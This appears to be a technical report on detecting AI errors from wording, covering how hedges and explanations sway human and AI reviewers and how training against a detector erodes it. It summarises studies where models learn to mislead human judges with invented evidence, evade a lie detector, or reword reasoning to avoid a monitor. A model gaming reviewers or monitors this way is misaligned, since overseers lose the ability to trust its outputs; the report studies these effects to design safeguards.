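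| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | −0.07 |

Both hedged versions made people more cautious, with almost the same criterion in each. Hedges improved people's judgement only in the version where they appeared on wrong moves alone, and sensitivity there was about four times as high as in the other version.

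In the version with well-placed hedges, the researchers added hedges to 36 moves that they knew were wrong. Acceptance of those moves fell from 59% with descriptions alone to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. No working system could place hedges this way, because that would require knowing which answers were wrong, and many real errors come with no hedge.

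The realistic version added a hedge when the model's stated probabilities were spread widely over the possible pieces. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong moves it hedged, and from 87% to 49% for the right ones. The drop for right moves comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers present it as descriptive, so its size is uncertain. Participants who saw this version were clearly worse at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones than those who saw well-placed hedges, but not significantly worse than those who saw no hedges.

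Describing the piece added only about five words to the average message. It lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely changed acceptance of right moves, probably because people could compare the description with the original instruction.

Hedges can help even when placed at random, if people have another way to check. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw the AI's answers without hedges (74.8% against 80.9%) and gave more right answers (72.8% against 63.9%).

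In this study, first-person hedges produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, although Poelitz and colleagues cite it as finding none. Because the AI was right half the time, accuracy would not have changed if agreement had dropped equally for its right and wrong answers. People must therefore have become more selective about when to agree. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not significant.

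Part of the reason may be that hedges led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. However, their accuracy was similar, at 75.7% for hedged answers and 73.6% for the others. The hedges may have made people more careful with unhedged answers too. Participants in the puzzle study had no outside source, so when a correct move was hedged, they could do little except doubt it.

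The exact phrase also affects how much people rely on an answer. In a test reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and none that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". A model's choice of phrase may not justify such large differences, because Liu and Cohan found that the average confidence levels associated with a model's different markers were similar.

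People also disagree about what hedges mean. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite research in which "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also note that people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status. A reviewer may therefore misjudge whether a hedge is a real warning or just politeness.

### Longer explanations and trust

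*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to judge from explanations alone whether models' answers were correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. With ordinary explanations, participants' ratings had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about correctness that was in the token probabilities.

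In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and confidence of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones had a median of 34. The briefest version was a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences, and the statistical test gave evidence that there was no difference. These scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the confident and doubtful wording without regard to whether the answer was right.

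The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, so a reviewer can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing how to correct it. Across those experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

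*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In the study, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Readers may therefore take a long explanation as a sign of care, while on many tasks a classifier learns to associate longer text with errors. A length-based detector would then send reviewers the explanations most likely to persuade them. If it flagged 600 errors and the extra length raised reviewers' acceptance rate from 50% to 60%, 360 errors would remain instead of 300. Steyvers and colleagues did not test cases where length itself signals error, so this risk is plausible but unproven. Training can also make wrong answers more persuasive for reasons other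 than length.

A reader has a large advantage over a word-based classifier because the reader can compare the explanation with the input. For example, a reader can see that the hedge in the floating object explanation is not about the label. A review step should make that comparison easy.

### How AI reviewers respond to explanations

AI reviewers are cheaper than people, but hedges can mislead them even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and another model's answer to mark. The researchers added hedges to both right and wrong answers without changing their content, so the hedges should not have affected the marks.

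The table shows how often two of the judges marked GPT-4's answers correctly.

| Judge | Right answers, no hedge | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, no hedge | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |

Both judges rejected more answers of each kind when the answers contained hedges. By the formulas above, GPT-4o's criterion fell from 0.27 to −0.29 and its d′ from 2.37 to 1.84. GPT-4 Turbo, however, became slightly more lenient with the same hedged answers. Human judges, who also had reference answers, were 87.3% accurate on answers without hedges and 87.0% accurate on answers with them. That comparison used only 100 answers of each kind. All five models are old, so a team should test its own judge.

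Like a grader's bias about length, this bias can make an uninformative signal look useful. Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and 20% of each group contain a hedge, so hedges provide no information about errors. If GPT-4o marked the answers at the rates in the table, it would mark about 256 wrong. About 30% of those would contain a hedge, compared with 16% of the answers it marked right. Hedging would then have an AUROC of 0.57 when measured against GPT-4o's marks, about the same as the real signal in the study of 1,169 short factual answers.

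AI reviewers can also become more suspicious when they see a longer account of how another model reached its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against requirements such as price and service. The models always saw customer reviews, and when a recommendation was wrong, one review exposed the mistake. The researchers varied only the accompanying account of how the recommendation had been checked, which came from a template and not from a real reasoning trace. The longest accounts stated that the restaurant met the requirement in question, which was false when the recommendation was wrong.

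| Account shown | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| A check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, with an extra verification step | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

False alarms rose from 39% to 60%, while the models still caught almost every error. Chen and colleagues conclude that the explanations changed the models' criterion but not their sensitivity. The result for false alarms is convincing. The result for sensitivity is less convincing because the errors were so easy to find that sensitivity had little room to change, and when a reviewer rejects every wrong answer, d′, the measure of sensitivity, depends on a statistical correction. The experiment also doesn't show whether a persuasive explanation could hide an error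 that is harder to see.

The effect varied widely between models. The false-alarm rate for Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 58% with no explanation to 96% with the longest one, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen's stated confidence was not useful for spotting false alarms, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

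Many false alarms arose because the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described. In about 60% of false alarms, the model's stated reason was that it could not match a review to a restaurant. When the researchers added the names, this reason disappeared, and Qwen's false-alarm rate with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. Adding the names solved only part of the problem, because the rate was still much higher than the 25% with names and no account.

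Chen and colleagues also calculate when the extra suspicion would be worthwhile. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, adding a detailed account prevents seven missed errors but causes 105 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10% of recommendations were wrong, the same rates would give 1.4 fewer missed errors and 189 more false alarms, so a missed error would have to be more than 135 times as bad.

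### Designing the review step

A team has to decide whether reviewers see the flag, the explanation or both. Like a hedge, a flag can make reviewers doubt right answers. In the earlier example where 10% of outputs were wrong, only a quarter of the flagged answers were wrong, so a reviewer who rejected them all would lose 1,800 right answers to remove 600 errors. A label such as "about one in four answers like this is wrong" would be more accurate than "likely error".

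The most useful part of an explanation to show reviewers is the part they can check, such as a quotation next to the passage it came from. This would give them the kind of help that the piece descriptions gave in the puzzle study, but they may still be overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw retrieved passages, an explanation or both had an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even when their judgements were wrong. For AI reviewers that are too suspicious, Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarising the account of the checking, or having a separate model verify it.

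The team can also have reviewers answer before they see the model's answer. For the classroom labels, a reviewer would label the teacher's remark, read the model's label and explanation, and then give a final label. Suppose the reviewer's first labels are right in 150 of 200 cases. After reading the explanations, the reviewer corrects 18 wrong labels but changes 12 right ones to wrong. The score rises slightly, to 156, but the team needs the first labels to see that the explanations misled the reviewer 12 times.

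This approach takes longer and works only if reviewers can answer the questions unaided. Kim and colleagues decided against it because they had chosen questions they did not expect participants to be able to answer alone.

The team should mix its random sample of unflagged outputs in with the flagged ones, without any sign of which is which. The share of unflagged outputs that reviewers reject is not the error rate, because reviewers make mistakes too. If they reject a share H of wrong answers and F of right ones, the error rate is:

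error rate = (share rejected − F) ÷ (H − F)

Suppose 5.3% of unflagged outputs are wrong, and reviewers reject 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. They will reject about 8.4% of the unflagged outputs, and more than half of those rejections will be mistaken. With the unrounded rejection rate, the formula recovers the true error rate: (0.08445 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.053.

The team can estimate H and F by adding outputs whose correctness it already knows. AI reviewers need this test too. When Kou and colleagues had two AI judges count how often a model revised its reasoning, one reported a fall from 26.0% to 12.9% during training. Human experts who labelled the same 60 sentences found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

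A team can use the same known outputs to test whether explanations help. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users. The team could randomly assign reviewers to see the explanation or not, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. With 100 independent judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones in each group, the standard error of each difference between groups could be as large as seven percentage points. A sample that size is enough to detect a 25-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers, but not a five-point fall in acceptance of right ones. With 1,000 of each, the standard error would be at most about two points.

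## What happens when models are trained against the signal

The differences in wording that a text-based detector relies on are a by-product of training, and further training can remove them. Rewards meant for something else, such as pleasing human raters, can discourage expressions of doubt. Developers can also include the detector's score in the reward, which directly reinforces wording that avoids flags. Even without further training, a team selects for such wording to some extent if it compares several prompts or model versions and keeps the one with the fewest flags.

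### How the reward can rise while errors stay the same

Suppose developers train a model with this reward:

reward = correctness − λ × detector score

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The detector score is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the penalty for a flag. The table shows 1,000 answers before training and two possible results of training, with λ set to 0.5. It uses the example detector from the start of the report, which flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones before training.

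| | Before training | Fewer errors | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Answers flagged | 240 | 220 | 120 |
| Errors among them | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Precision | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 5.3% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| Average reward | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If training only makes the wording firmer, the model gives the same answers but drops the phrases that triggered half of its flags. The overall error rate stays at 10%, and the number of unchecked errors rises from 40 to 70. Precision doesn't change, so reviewers who see only flagged answers would notice nothing but a lighter workload. If training instead reduces errors, precision falls, and the same reviewers might conclude that the detector had got worse.

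A version of the model that never triggered the detector would earn an average reward of 0.90, the same as a version that made no errors but kept its old style, so the reward gives no reason to expect one result over the other. Correcting a wrong answer raises the reward by 1.2 on average, while rewording a flagged answer raises it by 0.5. But the model can correct an answer only if it can find the right one, whereas it can reword any of the 240 flagged answers. If λ were above 1, a wrong answer without a flag would earn more than a right answer with one.

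Making λ very small may not solve the problem, because GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, rescales rewards. It samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. In the formula that Lee and colleagues give, it divides each answer's lead over the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four sampled answers are wrong and only one escapes the flag. Since all four are equally incorrect, training can reinforce only whatever helped that one avoid the flag. With λ at 0.5, its lead is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.217, which gives 1.73. Cutting λ to 0.05 shrinks both tenfold, so the result is still 1.73. On questions that a model always gets wrong, the detector's score therefore has its full effect at almost any λ. A variant called DR-GRPO omits the division, so a smaller λ would weaken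 the effect there.

### Human preferences and expressions of doubt

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* traces a bias against expressing doubt from preference data to reward models and RLHF-trained models. In the preference datasets, phrases that weaken a claim appeared in 5.02% of the responses people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The gap is small, but a reward model trained on these datasets gave such phrases an average score of −1.86, compared with 0.82 for phrases that strengthen a claim and 4.03 for plain statements. The test responses were only openings such as "I think it's", so the scores did not depend on whether an answer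 was right. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, while the versions trained with RLHF used more strengthening phrases.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a major leaderboard. They argue that a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than the same answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. When the right answer contained the hedge, the accuracy with which the models ranked it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

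The effect on a detector depends on which hedges disappear. If training removes half the hedges from right and wrong answers alike, a hedge will still raise the odds of error by the same factor, but a detector that flags hedged answers will find only half as many errors. If training removes hedges mainly from wrong answers, each remaining hedge will also be weaker evidence of error.

Fein and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They compare a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, find the direction in which the two differ, and remove it before the model calculates its score. After this change, reward models preferred plain wording when they ranked the plain answers correctly and hedged wording when they ranked them wrongly.

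Reward models can also favour high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a random confidence score to each response, from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. Reward models consistently rated the response with the higher score higher, even when the two responses were otherwise identical and people had rejected them. The researchers then compared two small models before and after standard training with a reward model. Accuracy generally improved, but stated confidence became less calibrated and worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

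Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which RLHF made token probabilities less calibrated but made stated percentages better calibrated. So a team can't conclude that a model's stated confidence is useless just because the model was trained with RLHF.

Training on human feedback can also make a model argue more convincingly for wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used two reward models, one based on human judgements of such arguments and one on general chat preferences. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage.

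Training with the task-specific reward raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, and training with the general reward raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. People approved more answers overall, but the model was barely more accurate. It had learned to select favourable evidence, invent evidence, and make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

These changes would affect the text signals differently. Counting hedges would miss a confident argument built on an invented quotation, but searching the passage for the quotation would catch it. Neither method would catch a confident argument that quotes the passage accurately but ignores stronger evidence against its answer. Wen and colleagues tested a probe rather than a text-based detector. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained a model to produce, but did no better than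 chance on the errors in their own study.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many reasoning models learn from a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on expressed doubt, so a confident guess that turns out right scores the same as a well-supported answer.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model in this way on questions that require facts from two passages, one or both of which were sometimes missing. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50. The calibration error was 0.37, equal to the error rate, as it would be if a model claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

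A model whose stated confidence has become uninformative may still write reasoning that helps a detector flag errors. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to predict correctness from the question and the first model's reasoning, and it had an AUROC of 0.66. Some of that performance may come from the question alone, since the second model could use its difficulty to predict errors.

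Right-or-wrong rewards can also change how often a model uses particular words. Kou and colleagues tracked the use of "wait" during the training of several open models. In Olmo-3, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised the frequency of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens. A rule that flagged traces with more than eight uses per 1,000 tokens would have flagged the average trace only after this training.

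Kou and colleagues tested what the word "wait" signals by giving the model a partly finished solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added. They recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an added error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.4 | 2.9 |
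| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |

The trained model used "wait" more readily after correct steps, but it was also better at distinguishing faulty steps from correct ones. A model that notices a faulty step may go on to correct it, so using "wait" more often after errors could lead to more right answers. The word therefore didn't necessarily become a better sign of a wrong final answer.

When Olmo-3 had first learned from written reasoning traces and preference data, reinforcement learning raised the frequency of "wait" only from 3.9 to 4.5 per 1,000 tokens. In a third experiment, the researchers taught a small Qwen model to use "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 traces, then trained it with a right-or-wrong reward. Although the reward did not penalize the word, its frequency fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to zero in about three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. More than a fifth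 of the answers were still wrong, but a detector that counted "wait" would have scored them the same as the right ones. A further run with a higher token limit gave almost the same result, so the pressure to finish within the limit does not explain why the word disappeared.

### Rewards for brevity

Reward models used to favour long responses, and some now favour short ones. Fein and colleagues had a model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of about 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model they tested chose the correct solution more often when it was long, while several newer ones chose it less often. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove any preference for longer text, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this selection went too far.

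Developers can also reward short reasoning directly. Lee and colleagues tested a bonus for correct traces only:

total bonus = 0.2 × (length of the shortest correct trace ÷ length of this trace)

If the shortest correct trace for a problem has 1,000 tokens, a correct trace of 4,000 tokens gets a bonus of 0.05. Average accuracy was almost the same with the bonus (56.9%) as without it (57.0%), but accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 61.8% to 58.5%.

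The bonus could make a length-based detector better or worse. It applies only to correct traces, so it might shorten those and widen the length gap between right and wrong answers. But the model doesn't know in advance which attempts will succeed, so it might shorten all of them and narrow the gap. Lee and colleagues do not report how well length predicted errors after training. Training does not always weaken a text signal. In Devic and colleagues' experiment, training that rewarded correctness without a bonus slightly strengthened the length signal.

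### The closest tests of training against a detector

None of these studies trains a model directly against a text-based error detector. Three come close, although each differs in an important way.

Lee and colleagues count hedges as a sign of overthinking but do not penalize them directly. Their method, DASH, looks for points in a trace where the model commits to an answer. It reinforces the stretch of reasoning before a right answer and penalizes the stretch before a wrong one, so it penalizes a hedge only when the hedge is in a stretch that leads to a wrong answer.

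Adding DASH to DR-GRPO reduced hedging by 13%, from 0.61 to 0.53 markers per 100 tokens, but reduced errors by only 3%, from 41.9% to 40.6%. Someone who used hedging to track reliability would have overestimated the improvement. The study doesn't report whether hedging predicted errors after training. It had already been a weak signal, since hedges were about equally common in right and wrong traces of similar length.

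Phrases such as "that's not possible" became 13% more common with DASH. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the model handles mistakes, because it more often noticed a contradiction and resolved it. Correct traces contained an average of 0.92 such corrections with DASH and 0.47 with ordinary GRPO. Wrong traces from the original model had more of these phrases, so a detector trained on that model could mistake successful corrections for signs of error. On AIME 2025, however, the phrases became more common while accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

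In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence. A third of the reward depended on whether the answer was right, a third on how many details from the question the reasoning explained, and a third on whether the reasoning went from the evidence to the explanation. A language model judged the last two from the text.

Training that also rewarded explaining details raised the share of details explained from 33.1% to 52.9% in one of the models, while training on correctness alone raised it to 39.1%. Average accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points higher with the added reward. Rewarding a property of the text can therefore improve answers when that property is part of good reasoning. But the text changed much more than accuracy, and the averages do not show whether explaining more details still distinguished right answers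 from wrong ones.

Salimi and colleagues left hedges out of the reward because a model could earn credit by hedging excessively. Hedging still increased from 0.87 to 1.37 markers per trace, compared with 0.92 after training on correctness alone. A detector with a fixed limit on hedges would have flagged more answers from the more accurate model.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), the third study, concerns lies instead of errors. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful response and one that contradicted information in the prompt. A lie detector helped to label which response was better. A truthful response scored 1, a lie that the detector missed scored 2, and a lie that it caught scored −1.

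If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. This is less than 1, the reward for telling the truth, when t is above one-third. But a model can still get 2 by telling only the kinds of lie that escape the detector, so whether training produces honesty depends partly on whether the model learns which kinds those are.

Cundy and Gleave identify three conditions that matter:

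- **Exploration.** With GRPO, which trains on new responses that the model writes itself, some models lied in more than 85% of their responses while evading the detector. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, models lied in fewer than 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.
- **Detector accuracy.** GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught a high enough share of lies.
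- **Distance from the original model.** GRPO also produced honest models when a strong enough penalty kept the trained model close to its starting point.

Cundy and Gleave's detector reads a network's activations, but they always applied it to those of the original model as that model processed each response. The trained model could therefore evade the detector only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. In this respect, the experiment resembles training against a text classifier.

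Errors may be a harder case than lies. The prompt in each lie experiment contained the truth, so the model could always respond honestly. A model that doesn't know the correct answer lacks that option, and if it has to answer, it can avoid a flag only by changing its wording. Text-based error detectors are also much less accurate than the best lie detectors, and low detector accuracy was one of the conditions that favoured evasion. Cundy and Gleave also cite Baker and colleagues, who found that a model's written reasoning changed to avoid triggering a monitor once the monitor affected its reward.

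### Choosing prompts and model versions by their flags

Even without training, a team that chooses the prompt with the fewest flags can end up favouring firmer wording. With the detector in the table, each one-point fall in the error rate lowers the share of flagged answers by only 0.4 points, so a prompt that halves errors from 10% to 5% reduces flags from 24% to 22%. A prompt that asks for a confident tone might reduce flags to 12% without preventing any errors, and the team would then choose that prompt.

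Prompts can easily change how models express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. With a neutral prompt, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When the prompt cast the model as a citizen answering a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. The match between expressed uncertainty and the accuracy of the answers also varied widely between settings.

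Sampling settings also affect how often a model writes words like "wait". When Kou and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 1.0 to 0.6, the trained Olmo-3 model's use of "wait" rose from 12.4 to 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. A new temperature may therefore need a new cut-off, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

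Choosing once among five prompts has less effect than thousands of training steps, because the team can pick only from wording that already exists. The effect grows if the team repeats the comparison for every release, or generates hundreds of prompts automatically and keeps the best. A team can also select against the signal unintentionally, for example when a manager treats a falling flag rate as proof that the product has improved.

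### Rewards that make doubt more accurate

Training can strengthen the link between expressed doubt and error if the reward compares the two. Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer and used this reward:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward is:

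p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and the score is then p². An answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if the model states 30%, but −0.27 if it states 90%. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some penalties for inaccurate probabilities, such as the logarithmic score, lack this property. When a model correctly states its confidence p, its average reward with this score is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). The reward is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, but 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. The model could therefore get a higher reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence than by making an honest attempt.

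With the Brier penalty, accuracy on the two-passage questions was 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from right-or-wrong training. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.69, and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the average AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.50 after right-or-wrong training, but the calibration error was 0.21. Stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on new tasks, but the percentages were less accurate.

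Leng and colleagues developed a version for tasks without answer keys. It removes the confidence from a response, has the reward model score what is left, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward for a response that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 from the reward for one that scores one point below. This adjustment reduced calibration error compared with standard training, but it depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses. If the reward model scores a persuasive wrong answer above average, the adjustment will reward confidence in it.

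Both methods train the number the model states. They don't show whether words such as "perhaps" would also become more informative, or whether a detector based on length or cited evidence would keep working. A team that can train its own model may prefer to use the stated number as its risk score and keep the text classifier as a separate check.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep the detector's score out of the reward. The score can still enter training indirectly, for example if developers remove flagged responses from the training data. Cundy and Gleave warn that showing human labellers alerts from a lie detector is equivalent to their own set-up, because the alerts affect the labels, which affect the model. The same would apply if reviewers saw error flags and their verdicts later became training data. Reviewers who label data for training should therefore not see the flags.

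Training a model on human preferences, right-or-wrong rewards or brevity bonuses can weaken the detector even if the detector itself is kept out of training. Teams that buy access to a model cannot control this training and may not know which of these methods the provider used, so they can only measure the effects.

A second detector that isn't used in training or selection can reveal some of these changes. If the share of answers flagged by the first detector falls from 24% to 12% while the second detector's share stays at 24%, the wording has probably changed more than the error rate has. The second detector should use different evidence, such as agreement between repeated samples or a check of quotations against the input, because two detectors that both look for hedging words would probably miss the same errors. The second detector stops being independent if the team starts choosing models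 by its score. None of these studies tests a second detector in this way.

As after any change of model, the team should recheck the true error rate and the detector's AUROC on a fresh random sample that includes unflagged answers. A sample of 500 would estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the "fewer errors" case (5%) from the "firmer wording" case (10%) in the first table. The fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60 is harder to detect. With 500 graded answers from each version and a 10% error rate, the expected fall is only about twice its standard error, so a team that relies heavily on the detector should grade more answers.
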